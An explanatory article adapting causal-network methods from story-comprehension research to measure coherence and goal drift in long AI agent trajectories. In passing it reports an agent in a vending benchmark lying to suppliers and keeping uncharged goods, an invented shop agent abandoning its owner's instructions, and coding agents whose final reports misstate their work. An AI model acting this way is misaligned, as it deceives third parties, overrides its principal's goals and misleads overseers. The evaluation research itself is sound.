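# Using story comprehension research to measure causal coherence in long AI agent trajectories

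## Why compare an AI agent's trajectory to a story?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward an assigned goal. Most agents today run on a language model. The model reads a description of the situation, writes out its reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search or an e-mail account. The tool returns text, and the cycle repeats. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, with what the agent observed, wrote and did at each step. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), a work on coding agents, represents a trajectory as a sequence of n steps, τ = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), which a program can extract from the agent's event log without using a model.

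Trajectories can be very long. A single run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Checking whether the agent kept to its assignment means searching through those messages. Psychologists who study reading have worked on a similar problem for decades. They score how the events of a story follow from one another and how a character's actions serve that character's goals. Whether their methods carry over to agents depends on how closely a trajectory resembles a story and on what one wants to measure.

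### A shop run by an agent

Suppose an owner hands a small neighbourhood grocery to an agent for one year. She tells it to keep everyday food on the shelves and make a profit. She puts $20,000 into the shop's account and will add no more. In December she looks at the bank balance. A real log of the year would have thousands of entries, but ten steps are enough to summarize it.

| Step | Month | What happens |
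|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales records | January | The agent reads last year's records and sees that milk, bread and eggs bring in most customers. |
| 2. Failed order | January | It orders these goods from the cheapest wholesaler and pays a $600 deposit. Nothing arrives. |
| 3. New supplier | February | It looks for another wholesaler and signs a contract with a local one. |
| 4. Full shelves | March | The groceries arrive and regular sales begin. |
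| 5. Logo | May | It spends a week designing a logo, which it never uses. |
| 6. Broken fridge | July | The fridge breaks down and the milk spoils. |
| 7. Mugs | July | To fill the empty shelf, it buys a box of souvenir mugs. They sell out within days, at a high margin. |
| 8. Bigger mug order | September | It spends the money it had set aside for the fridge repair on more mugs. |
| 9. New priority | October | It writes in its notes that gifts are now the shop's main business, and stops ordering food. |
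| 10. Holiday sales | December | The gifts sell out. The year closes with $26,400 in the bank. |

The example is invented, but similar shops exist. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a modified version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money, and employees goaded the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Since April 2026, another agent has managed Andon Market, a real San Francisco store with human staff. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reported that the agent decided in August to dismiss one of them.

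### What the closing balance leaves out

The grocery's bank balance rose by $6,400 over the year to $26,400, but the business is no longer a grocery. A second agent that sold milk and bread all year could end with the same balance, so the owner could not tell the two agents apart by their balances.

Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, ran new models through its vending test. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. Astra never lied, while Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to pull. The evidence came from the models' reasoning, notes and e-mails. Sol did not strictly abandon its assignment, because it was told in its prompt that it would be judged only on its bank balance.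 The grocery owner has a different complaint, since she asked for food on the shelves and the balance does not measure that.

Outcome scores can mislead in other ways too. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) points out that an agent may reach a correct result by a fragile or poorly grounded route, and that a failed run may still show where the process broke down. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. *AutoVend* (2026), a test of simulated vending operations, lists several measures that evaluators now use alongside the final result, including progress rates and the attribution of gains and losses to particular actions.

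Reading the log one step at a time might not help the owner, because each step looks reasonable on its own. Buying the mugs made sense because an empty shelf earns nothing, and shopkeepers normally reorder what sells out. By October, gifts were in fact earning more than milk. The departure is only visible when someone compares the October note with the January instructions.

*Global Coherence* (2026) measured the same pattern in a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for its runs and no single run was a mistake, but the team used about three times its limit. Showing the agents the running total did not fix the problem. The shop's case is different because its only agent had its instructions from the start, while the team's limit was shared and no agent was responsible for it. But an agent that works mainly from its recent notes may be in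 much the same position as a team member with a partial view. Researchers call such movement away from an assigned goal "goal drift", and some tests now check for it directly.

### How far the analogy holds

Described without the word "agent", the shop's year reads like a short story in which a shopkeeper wants something, a wholesaler cheats her, a fridge breaks, and a box of mugs changes her mind about what she wants. *Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) gives the similarity between stories and everyday life as a reason to study stories, since in both, people pursue goals and run into obstacles. In computer science, *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014) presents a program that generates stories by planning, because a plan and a plot are both ordered sets of actions that turn one state of the world into another.

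Their work also includes an example similar to the closing balance. If an ordinary planning program is asked for a story in which the king ends up dead and the princess locked in the tower, it may return a two-step plan in which the princess kills the king and then locks herself in. The end state is correct, but a reader has no idea why she did either thing.

The analogy is useful because psychologists have procedures for scoring such structure. One of them tests pairs of events for necessity. *Time and Narrative*, a study of storytelling by autistic children, counted two events as causally connected if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. The test also works on the shop. The agent would not have looked for a new supplier if the order had arrived, so the failed order and the search are connected. Drawing the logo is not connected to any later event, because the rest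 of the year would have gone the same way without it. Applying the test to every pair of events produces a map of the causal connections in the whole story.

The likeness has limits, mostly because stories have authors, who select and arrange events. Literary theorists distinguish everything that happens in the story world, the *fabula*, from the part that the narrator chooses to tell, the *sjuzet*. In *Coherence*, Toolan (2011) quotes Aristotle, who wanted a plot so tight that removing any incident would dislocate the whole. Toolan observes that few long novels meet that standard. A trajectory isn't composed to meet it, because the software records whatever the agent does. The log in *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-searching agents, keeps the unsuccessful searches, the intermediate revisions and the candidates that the agent left out of its answer. The logo stays in the shop's log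 for the same reason.

According to the theory in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994), readers try to explain why a text mentions each action and event. This is sensible with a story, because the author had a reason to include them. Toolan adds that people assume a text is coherent until the evidence against it is overwhelming. Someone who scores an agent's log with these habits may therefore infer connections that the run never had. They might decide, for example, that the logo must have helped the gift business somehow.

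An agent's plans and final reports are closer to stories than its log is. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these texts with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The final report referred to about one action in eleven. That figure is low partly because each claim in a report could match only one logged action, so a sentence summarizing ten edits counted once. Still, a language model given only the report could reconstruct at most about a fifth of the log. The further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. Other kinds of agents may report differently, but these findings are a good reason to apply story methods to the log rather than the report. The shop's year-end report could easily describe a manager who survived a bad supplier and found a winning product, without mentioning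 the logo or the fridge money.

### Three meanings of coherence

People use the word "coherence" for at least three properties of a trajectory, and the shop has them in very different amounts.

Causal coherence is the degree to which the steps are causally linked to one another and to an outcome. The shop example has high causal coherence because every step except the logo leads, directly or through other steps, to the holiday sales.

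Goal consistency is the degree to which the agent's actions keep serving its assigned goal. The shop agent does badly on this measure from September on, when it spends the fridge money on mugs. Characters in a well-made story may change their goals, and *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning* (2014) requires only that each change have a cause. The agent's change of priority has a cause, the runaway success of the mugs, but it is still a failure of goal consistency because the owner never changed her instructions. The links between July and October that raise the causal score are therefore also the steps by which the agent left its goal.

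Text can also be fluent and free of contradictions without being coherent. Linguists distinguish coherence from the visible ties between sentences, such as pronouns and repeated words, and Toolan reports a broad view among them that such ties are neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. In his example, one member of a couple at home remarks that the doorbell is ringing, and the other answers that he is in the bath. No word links the two remarks, yet they make sense together. An agent's notes can have the opposite problem, with ties between sentences but no coherence. The October note may be well written and agree with everything in the September notes, yet still announce the end of the grocery.

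Agent developers use "coherence" in another sense. *Vending-Bench* (2025) defines "long-term coherence" as the ability to do tasks over long time horizons, and its successor, the current vending test, measures this by the agent's bank balance. The balance measures success, but an agent could earn that money with a tightly linked trajectory or a messy one.

Research on reading also distinguishes local from global coherence. A step is locally coherent if it fits the step just before it, and globally coherent if it fits goals and facts established much earlier. Graesser and colleagues illustrate the difference with a character whom the text introduces as a vegetarian and who, much later, eats a hamburger. Readers slow down at the hamburger sentence even if it follows smoothly from the sentences around it, which they would not do if they checked each sentence only against the last few. Readers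 who are unmotivated or have little working memory, however, check only local fit. The two kinds of failure are distinct enough for clinicians to count them separately. *Linguistic Skills in Bilingual Children With Developmental Language Disorders* gives each child one error rate for utterances that do not connect with the preceding one, and another for repetition, filler and tangents. In the shop example, the bigger mug order is locally coherent, but the new priority, like the hamburger, conflicts with something established much earlier.

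### What a measure must show

Suppose someone proposes a coherence score for trajectories. Before anyone relies on it, it should pass two kinds of test.

Reliability means that different coders who score the same material reach the same result. Raw agreement is a poor guide to this, because coders also agree by luck. Most pairs of steps in a log have no causal link. If two coders each see a link in 10% of pairs, and place their labels at random, they will still agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

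κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 91% observed agreement, these coders would get a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Agreement can be good even on something as loosely defined as the coherence of a life story. In *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*, two raters scored autobiographical accounts on seven-point scales. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for causal and motivational coherence, 0.78 for thematic coherence and 0.72 for coherence in time. Papers on agent evaluation often leave out chance-corrected agreement. Caban examined 55 and found that 26 did not report it, but he picked the papers to cover known failure types, so the share in the whole field may differ.

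Validity means that a score measures what its users say it measures. Reliable scores can lack validity, since coders may agree perfectly because they all follow the same misleading cue. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory of psychological testing to tests of AI use, stresses that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. For example, a count of causal links could be a valid measure of causal coherence but an invalid measure of goal consistency. The paper also describes two standard threats to validity. A measure may leave out part of what it is meant to cover, as a link count does if it is made without checking the owner's instructions. Or it may respond to something irrelevant, such as an agent's habit of writing "because" in its notes.

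A process score should also give the evaluator new information. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) treats this as a question of incremental validity, meaning whether the score still predicts anything people care about once the outcome and cost of a run are known. In its experiments on agents that write software tests, the answer depended on the size of the language model used as the judge. Showing the judge the outcome changed its scores, while evidence about the process barely changed them. Such a judge might rate the shop's year as coherent because it ended with $26,400, a figure the owner already knew.

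## How do psychologists map the causes in a story?

Psychologists' causal maps of stories grew out of early AI research. In the 1970s Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, was trying to write programs that could understand short texts by supplying facts the texts leave out. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank discusses a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. The text doesn't connect the two, so the reader has to infer that the arsenic is probably for the current supervisor. Schank thought that memory represents a paragraph as a causal chain, in which each action creates the conditions for the next. Understanding the paragraph means inferring the missing links. For example, a program that knows how restaurant visits usually go can assume that a customer who ordered a hamburger sat down first.

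### From a chain to a network

Black and Bower brought the idea into the psychology of reading in "Story understanding as problem solving" (1980). On their account, the reader's problem is to find a sequence of causal links from the opening of a story to its outcome. *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension* (Cevasco and van den Broek, 2019) describes the model that grew out of this work, in which each event is either on the causal chain or a dead end. The chain starts with the characters and their goals, continues through attempts and results, and ends when the main character reaches the goal or fails.

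Cevasco and van den Broek's sample story has 14 statements. Pedro sees an advertisement for a phone, cannot afford it and takes a delivery job. He gets up early so that his afternoons are free for work, earns the money and buys the phone. Cevasco and van den Broek place 13 of the statements on the chain and treat the free afternoons as a dead end, though Pedro arguably needed them to do the job. The chain model cannot settle this because coders had no explicit criteria for a causal link. The model also allowed each event at most one cause and one consequence. Pedro bought the phone because he wanted it and because he had earned the money, but a chain can include only one of these causes.

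Three papers replaced the chain with a network. In "Causal cohesion and story coherence" (1984), Trabasso, Secco and van den Broek drew events as nodes and causal links as arrows, and let each node have any number of arrows. The causal chain became one part of this network. Trabasso and Sperry (1985) set out the coding procedure that later researchers followed. That paper and one by Trabasso and van den Broek (1985) also related the network to what readers remember and consider important.

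### Splitting the story

Coders start by dividing the text into events and states. In *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, Fletcher and Bloom (1988) ended a state at the end of every sentence, and at the end of a clause only if the clauses on either side had different causes or consequences. The clause rule is slightly circular, since a coder needs some idea of the causes before deciding what the units are.

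One of their texts, "The Farmer and the Donkey", has ten sentences, which these rules divide into 19 states. In paraphrase, they are:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | There is a farmer. |
| 2 | He wants his stubborn donkey in the barn. |
| 3 | He thinks of making his dog bark. |
| 4 | He expects the noise to scare the donkey inside. |
| 5 | The dog is lazy. |
| 6 | It will not bark. |
| 7 | The farmer asks his cat to scratch the dog. |
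| 8 | He expects a scratch to make the dog bark. |
| 9 | His luck is bad again. |
| 10 | The cat refuses. |
| 11 | He thinks she might scratch the dog if he angers her. |
| 12 | He picks up a large stone. |
| 13 | He drops it on her tail. |
| 14 | The cat gets angry. |
| 15 | She scratches the dog. |
| 16 | The dog barks. |
| 17 | The barking terrifies the donkey. |
| 18 | The donkey jumps into the barn. |
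| 19 | It stays there for days. |

### Testing pairs of events

The coder then takes pairs of states and asks whether the first helped cause the second. Cevasco and van den Broek list three criteria, which Trabasso and his colleagues adapted from philosophical and legal theories of causation.

Temporal priority means that a cause cannot come after its effect in the story's world, though the text may present them in a different order. Cevasco and van den Broek cite a passage from *The Call of the Wild* in which Jack London describes hours full of shock and surprise in one sentence and gives their cause in the next, which is that someone had flung his hero into a primitive world. The farmer story has a similar reversal, since the farmer must expect a scratch to work (state 8) before he asks for one (state 7).

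Operativity means that the cause is still in force when the effect occurs. The farmer's wish to have the donkey in the barn is in force until state 18. If the grocery's agent had repaired the fridge in August, the July breakdown could no longer explain an empty shelf in September, even though it came first.

The third criterion, necessity in the circumstances, is the test that linked the grocery's failed order to the search for a new supplier. Darnton, in *Inter-Episodic Relationships in Children's Narrative*, quotes the 1984 definition, under which event A is necessary for event B if B would not occur were A kept out of the world and events allowed to run on from there. The definition is limited to "the circumstances" because hardly any event is necessary for another in general. Many things can anger a cat, but in this story nothing else was about to, so she would have stayed calm if the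 farmer had not dropped the stone. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same effect.

Some coders also test for sufficiency by putting A into the world, letting events run on and asking whether B follows. The 1984 definition requires that B will occur, while van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000), in *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, require only that B be likely. In their example, a man called Jimmy walks through a doorway. Walking through is sufficient for being outside the room. It is necessary for slamming the door behind him, but not sufficient, because he could have done many other things instead. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for adjusting his collar. Van den Broek and colleagues consider a causal relation strongest when it is both necessary and sufficient.

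Their first experiment suggests that a coder who tests only for necessity will miss few causal links. Thirty students read a story and, at each of 16 points, wrote a sentence saying what happened next. Of the 480 sentences, 409 described a consequence of the sentence just before. The earlier event was necessary for the new one in 402 of these, and in 181 it was also sufficient. In the other seven, it was sufficient but not necessary.

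Testing every pair of events is practical for a short story. N events form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 171 for the farmer story. An agent log with 3,000 events, about the number of messages in the shortest *Vending-Bench 2* runs, has about 4.5 million pairs.

### Labelling the links

Once a pair has passed the tests, the coder gives the link one of four labels. Cevasco and van den Broek (2017), in *The importance of causality processing in the comprehension of spontaneous spoken discourse*, define them as follows:

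- **Physical causation** connects an event with a change that it produces in the physical state of a person or thing.
- **Motivation** connects a goal with an attempt to reach it.
- **Psychological causation** connects an event with someone's internal reaction to it, such as a feeling or a thought.
- **Enablement** connects an event with something it makes possible. The earlier event is necessary for the later one but not sufficient.

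The middle of the farmer story, from the dog's refusal (state 6) to its bark (state 16), has examples of all four. The link from state 7 to state 10 appears in Fletcher and Bloom's published diagram. The other ten links are illustrative, and other coders may draw some of them differently.

| Link | What if the first had not happened? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 6 → 8 | If the dog had barked, the farmer would not have started thinking about scratches. | Psychological causation |
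| 8 → 7 | If he had not expected a scratch to work, he would not have asked for one. | Motivation |
| 7 → 10 | The cat cannot refuse a request that nobody made. | Enablement |
| 10 → 11 | If the cat had agreed, he would have had no reason to anger her. | Psychological causation |
| 8 → 11 | If he had not expected a scratch to work, he would have had no use for an angry cat. | Motivation |
| 11 → 12 | Without the plan, he would have left the stone on the ground. | Motivation |
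| 11 → 13 | Even with the stone in his hand, he would not have dropped it on her tail. | Motivation |
| 12 → 13 | He cannot drop a stone that he is not holding. | Enablement |
| 13 → 14 | With nothing on her tail, the cat would have stayed calm. | Psychological causation |
| 14 → 15 | The cat had refused to scratch the dog when she was calm. | Motivation |
| 15 → 16 | The dog had refused to bark before the scratch. | Physical causation |

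Some of the labels are approximate. The link from 14 to 15 only roughly fits the definition of motivation, because anger is not a goal. State 8 is an expectation, so its two links also fit only loosely.

Other pairs get no arrow. The bad luck in state 9 is the narrator's comment on the cat's refusal, so the two states describe one setback and neither causes the other. The comment doesn't cause the plan in state 11 either, because the farmer would have thought of the plan without it. Picking up the stone (12) is necessary for the cat's anger (14), but only because it allows the farmer to drop the stone (13). The network model treats necessity as transitive, meaning that if A is necessary for B, and B for C, then A is necessary for C. The arrows from 12 to 13 and from 13 to 14 already show this connection, so there is no direct arrow from 12 to 14.

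The line between direct and indirect links is not always so clear. A coder could add an arrow from 6 to 7, reasoning that the farmer would not have asked the cat for help if the dog had been barking, regardless of what he expected a scratch to do.

### Marking the chain and computing scores

The coder traces every path of arrows from the opening to the outcome, and the events on those paths form the causal chain. According to Darnton, the 1984 paper classed an event as a dead end if its pathway stops or does not lead to the satisfaction of the goal, and took the term from Schank. The source is presumably Schank's *The structure of episodes in memory* (1975). So an event can have consequences and still be a dead end. If the grocery's agent had printed stickers of its unused logo and left them in a drawer, the logo and the stickers would both be dead ends, even though the logo led to the stickers.

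The coder also has to decide what the outcome is. The farmer gets what he wants when the donkey jumps into the barn (state 18). If that is the outcome, the donkey's long stay there (19) is a dead end. State 19 is on the chain if the coder instead takes the last event of the story as the outcome. Similarly, the grocery's holiday sales are on the chain if the outcome is the December bank balance, but are a dead end if it is the end of food sales in October.

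Three scores then describe the network. Let N be the number of events, L the number of links and C the number of events on the causal chain.

Links per event = L / N

Share of events on the chain = C / N

Mean distance between linked events = (sum of the distances between linked events) / L

In the third formula, the distance between two events is the difference between their positions in the text. For example, the link from event 7 to event 10 has a distance of 3.

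In the farmer fragment, the dog's refusal can serve as the opening and its bark as the outcome. The fragment has 11 states and 11 links, or 1.0 links per event. All the states except the remark about luck lie on the chain, a share of 10/11, or 91%. The link distances add up to 17, so the mean is about 1.5 positions. Most links therefore join events that are next to each other or nearly so. In the grocery example, the share on the chain is almost as high, at 9/10.

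Researchers also compute scores for single events. O'Brien and Myers (1987), in *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text*, counted the links to and from each unit of a text. The plan to anger the cat (11) has four links, the most in the fragment, and the remark about luck has none. They also measured causal distance, the number of links on the shortest path between two units. Asking the cat (7) and the dog's bark (16) are nine positions apart in the text but six links apart in the network, through states 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15.

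Causal distance and position in the text can differ by much more than that. In O'Brien and Myers's illustration, the fifth unit of a text is four links from the opening and the tenth is seven. Adding a link from the second unit to the eighth would bring the tenth unit causally closer to the opening than the fifth is.

All these numbers depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If picking up the stone and dropping it counted as one event, the fragment would have ten events and nine links. Links per event would fall from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the story hadn't changed. The scores of two texts are therefore comparable only if the coders divide both by the same rules.

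A map of a long text or log can use larger units than single events. Darnton used whole episodes as the nodes when she mapped 23 published children's books and 23 stories by children. Her map of *Little Red Riding Hood* has a setting and eight episodes. The girl's meeting with the wolf leads both to her lingering in the forest and to the wolf's arrival at the cottage, and the two paths join when she gets there herself. Maps of this size are easy to read, and they showed that the children's stories were much more often a single line of episodes than the published books were. But Darnton points out that an arrow between episodes does not show which of the events inside the first episode caused the second. In the grocery, a single node for "July" would contain both the broken fridge and the mugs, so the map would not show the link between them.

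Darnton also notes that the 1984 paper demonstrated the method only on artificial texts. Fletcher and Bloom's stories were equally tidy: each had ten sentences and four goals, and most goals served another goal in the same story. An agent's log is much less tidy than any of these texts.

### What to do with failed attempts

The cat refuses the farmer's request, the dog stays silent, and the donkey is no nearer the barn. The request and the refusal seem like dead ends, since neither gets the farmer closer to his goal.

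The necessity test gives a different answer. If the cat had agreed, she would have scratched the dog, and the farmer would have had no reason to make her angry, so he would not have dropped the stone. He later succeeded through the plan that her refusal prompted, so both the refusal and the request that led to it are on the causal chain.

Fletcher and Bloom's analysis supports the same conclusion, but not decisively. For each sentence, they list the state a reader would hold in memory as the latest one on the chain. When the reader reaches the farmer's new plan, that state is the cat's refusal. But their rule picks the most recent state that has a cause and no consequence yet, which could also be a state that later turns out to be a dead end.

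A different ending would change the coding. Suppose that after the cat refuses, the farmer gives up and goes indoors, and in the evening the donkey walks into the barn to eat some hay. The request and the refusal are the same as before, but they are now dead ends, because the donkey would have gone in even if the farmer had never spoken to the cat. Whether a failed attempt belongs to the chain depends on what comes after it. It belongs if the failure prompts another attempt that leads to the outcome.

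This choice greatly affects the scores. If a coder leaves out just the arrow from the cat's refusal to the new plan (10 → 11), states 7 and 10 no longer have a path to the dog's bark, and the share of the fragment's states on the chain drops from 91% to 73%.

Agent logs contain both kinds of failure. The grocery's failed order in January is on the chain for the same reason as the cat's refusal. If the agent had been negotiating with the local wholesaler anyway and would have signed the same contract, the failed order would be a dead end that cost $600. Because useful failures count as part of the chain, a high share of events on the chain does not mean that a run was efficient. An agent that fails twenty times and learns something useful from each failure can have every step on the chain.

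### Do ordinary readers see the same links?

The criteria come from philosophers and legal theorists, so readers without training might not recognize the links they produce. Trabasso, van den Broek and Suh tested this in 1989. They gave untrained judges pairs of clauses from four stories and asked them to rate how strongly the clauses in each pair were related.

In one experiment, researchers varied the causal distance between clauses. Judges' ratings of how related the clauses were fell linearly as this distance grew, independent of how far apart the clauses were in time or in their references to the same people and things. According to Cevasco and van den Broek, judges still rated two clauses joined by a series of links as more related than two with no causal connection. This supports the model's assumption that necessity carries over from link to link. The ratings also show that people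 experience causal connection as a matter of degree, while the map records only whether each link exists.

The other experiment varied the question and the type of link. When the judges applied the necessity test, they rated causal pairs differently from noncausal ones. They gave physical causation the highest ratings, followed by motivation, psychological causation and enablement. When they judged causing instead of necessity, they rated enablement differently from the other three types. The researchers concluded that the everyday idea of a cause draws on both necessity and sufficiency. An enabling event is necessary but not sufficient, which would explain why people hesitate to call it a cause. Cevasco and Buralli (2023), in *Construction of coherence in the comprehension of narratives*, also report that ratings dropped more when a pair violated temporal priority than when it failed the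 necessity test.

These results suggest that people labeling an agent's log would draw different causal maps depending on how the question is worded. Many of an agent's steps, such as logging in or opening a file, only make later steps possible. Annotators asked what caused an order may well skip the login, while those asked whether the order could have gone through without the login will probably include it.

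Tapiero, van den Broek and Quintana (2002), in *The Mental Representation of Narrative Texts as Networks*, studied the same four types of link with a different design. Participants rated pairs of sentences from stories they had read once, twice or not at all. The pairs differed in necessity and sufficiency, and the two sentences were either adjacent or further apart in the text. Both the causal properties and the distance between the sentences affected the ratings.

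Readers detected causal links between sentences that were not adjacent, which is encouraging for a method that depends on such links. But a second reading tended to strengthen only the links between adjacent sentences. If the same is true of logs, having annotators read a trajectory twice may not help much with links that span hundreds of steps. The grocery's owner would need those links to trace the October decision back to a fridge that broke down in July.

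## How reliable are these causal maps, and what do they predict about readers?

A causal map of even a ten-sentence story depends on dozens of yes-or-no judgments about pairs of events, and two coders may judge them differently. Some of the best-known studies report how well coders agreed on other tasks but not on the map. Fletcher and Bloom's 96% agreement is for two raters scoring what people remembered. *Effects of Social-Cognitive Processing Demands and Structural Importance on Narrative Recall* (Pavias, van den Broek and colleagues, 2016) reports a kappa of 0.77 for deciding which parts of a story were social and 0.82 for scoring recall, but none for the causal links.

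### How often do coders agree?

Van den Broek and colleagues had two judges compare each of the 480 sentences that their 30 students wrote with the story sentence just before it. The judges classed 414 of them (86%) as causally related. They agreed on 90% to 98% of their classifications, depending on the question. These agreement rates include agreement by chance, so the table gives an estimated kappa for each question, assuming that both judges used each label about as often as it appears in the final counts.

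| Question | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new sentence causally related to the one before? | 91% | 76% | 0.62 |
| If so, is it a cause or a consequence? | 98% | 97.6% | 0.16 |
| Is the link one of necessity, sufficiency or both? | 90% | 49% | 0.80 |

The highest agreement percentage is the least informative because only five of the 414 related sentences described a cause. Judges who called nearly every sentence a consequence would agree almost every time, even if they couldn't tell causes from consequences. With so few causes, rounding alone could put the kappa for this judgment anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

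The judges also had an easier job than someone who maps a whole story. They looked at one pair of neighbouring sentences at a time, and most of those pairs were linked. Someone mapping a whole story has to find the few linked pairs among many unlinked ones.

In the study reported in *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events* (Lee and Chen, 2022), eighteen coders watched short films, each divided into 10 to 35 events, and listed the pairs in which one event was a strong cause of the other. Any two coders' lists for a film had an average overlap of only 0.31, measured as the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two coders each listed 20 pairs, that overlap would mean they had nine or ten in common. Each coder decided what counted as a strong cause. The necessity test might produce better agreement, but this study can't show how much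 better.

Averaging over many coders makes the scores more reliable. When Lee and Chen scored each event's causal connectedness from a single coder's list, the scores correlated at only 0.34 between coders. But they based their final scores on 12 or 13 coders per film. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average from the correlation between single coders, gives about 0.86 for 12 coders and about 0.61 for three. *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory*, which borrowed the method, used one rater for each path through one of its stories and three for each path through the other. Using 12 coders is practical for a five-minute film, but probably not for an agent's log with thousands of steps.

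### What people recall from a short story

Fletcher and Bloom tested whether causal maps predict memory. Their 48 participants, psychology students at the University of Minnesota, each read eight ten-sentence stories, including the one about the farmer and his donkey. They then saw the titles of four of the stories and wrote down as much of each as they could remember.

To score the answers, Fletcher and Bloom broke each story into propositions, which are small units of meaning such as "the dog is lazy". The farmer story has 49. They then asked how well three features of a proposition predicted the share of students who recalled it:

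- Whether it came from a state on the causal chain explained 24% of the variance, meaning the variation in recall from one proposition to another.
- The number of causal links to and from its state explained 22%.
- The number of other propositions that referred to the same person, object or event explained 2%.

The first two percentages can't be added together, because states on the chain also tend to have many links. All three features together explained 27% of the variation in recall. Chain status added five percentage points to what the other two features explained, the number of links added two, and shared references added none. The causal map therefore predicted recall far better than repeated mentions of the same things did, but almost three quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

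### What readers keep in mind

Fletcher and Bloom also wanted to know why causally connected material is easier to remember. They started from a model that Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk had published in 1978. In this model a reader takes in a text one sentence or major clause at a time and carries a few earlier propositions along in short-term memory. Each such step is a cycle, and every cycle that a proposition spends in short-term memory gives the reader another chance to store it for good. If the chance per cycle is p, the probability of recalling a proposition after k cycles is

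1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all k chances fail. With p = 0.3, a proposition has a 30% chance of recall if it stays for one cycle, 51% if it stays for two, and 83% if it stays for five.

What readers keep in mind as they read therefore affects what they later recall. Fletcher and Bloom compared three strategies. In the leading-edge strategy, from the original model, the reader keeps a topical proposition and recent propositions connected to it by shared references. In the current-state strategy, the reader keeps the latest state on the causal chain. In the third strategy, the reader keeps this state and also the most specific goal the character is pursuing at that point.

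The strategies make different predictions about the cat's refusal to scratch the dog and the narrator's remark about the farmer's bad luck, which are in the same sentence. A leading-edge reader holds both for four more sentences, or five cycles in all, so with p = 0.3 each has an 83% chance of recall. A current-state reader drops the remark at once, because it isn't on the chain, and keeps the refusal for one more sentence. The chances are then 30% for the remark and 51% for the refusal. (The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Fletcher and Bloom fitted p separately for each strategy and text.)

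In the model, a reader can notice a causal link only when both of its ends are in short-term memory at the same time, so a strategy also determines which links the reader can notice. Fletcher and Bloom predicted recall from how long each proposition stayed in short-term memory and how many causal links and shared references the strategy would reveal.

| Strategy | Causal links a reader could detect | Variance in recall explained |
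|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge | 43% | 21% |
| Current-state | 61% | 31% |
| Current-state plus goal | 70% | 27% |

A control strategy kept the same number of propositions as the current-state strategy but picked them at random. It explained 18%, entirely because of links within single sentences, which any reader would notice.

A reader who kept the goal in mind would find the most links, but the strategy without the goal fitted the students' recall best. Fletcher and Bloom suggest that keeping the goal in mind takes up too much memory, and that readers return to it when the story stops making sense from one sentence to the next. They did not test whether 31% is reliably better than 27%, so this is weak evidence that readers stop keeping the goal in mind. It does show that we can predict recall about as well without assuming that they keep it in mind.

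Finally, Fletcher and Bloom combined the current-state predictors with the scores from the full causal map. The map scores added only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that a causal link helps memory only if the reader has both states in mind at the same time. That would be a problem for anyone interested in long-range structure, such as the path from the grocery's January instructions to its October change of priority.

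### Links between distant events

Other experiments found that readers do remember distant causal links. In three experiments reported in *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* (van den Broek and Lorch, 1993), people read brief stories and then decided as fast as they could whether they recognized particular events. Just before each event, they read a sentence that reminded them either of the story in general or of one specific event in it. They responded faster after a reminder of a causally related event than after a general reminder or a reminder of an unrelated event.

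The advantage appeared even when the two events were not adjacent in the text. The network model predicts this, while a linear chain of neighbouring events does not. The result need not contradict Fletcher and Bloom, because a reader who needs an earlier event to explain a new one may recall it, so that both are in short-term memory together.

O'Brien and Myers measured how long people take to recall a detail from a story. In one passage, a woman called Cathy goes Christmas shopping. She finds a doll for her daughter near the beginning and buys a pie at a bakery near the end. After reading it, students answered questions such as what Cathy had bought at the bakery, and a voice-activated timer recorded how soon they spoke. Position in the text made no difference. In the first experiment, response times averaged 1.94 seconds for early items and 1.95 seconds for late ones.

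Within individual passages, though, one item often came to mind faster than the other, and the causal map predicted which. Five causal measures, mostly distances along the map's links, explained 80% of the variance in these time differences. A second experiment, in which students counted backward for eight seconds before each question, produced almost the same figure. Four causal measures explained 68% of the variance in separate ratings of which item mattered more to the passage.

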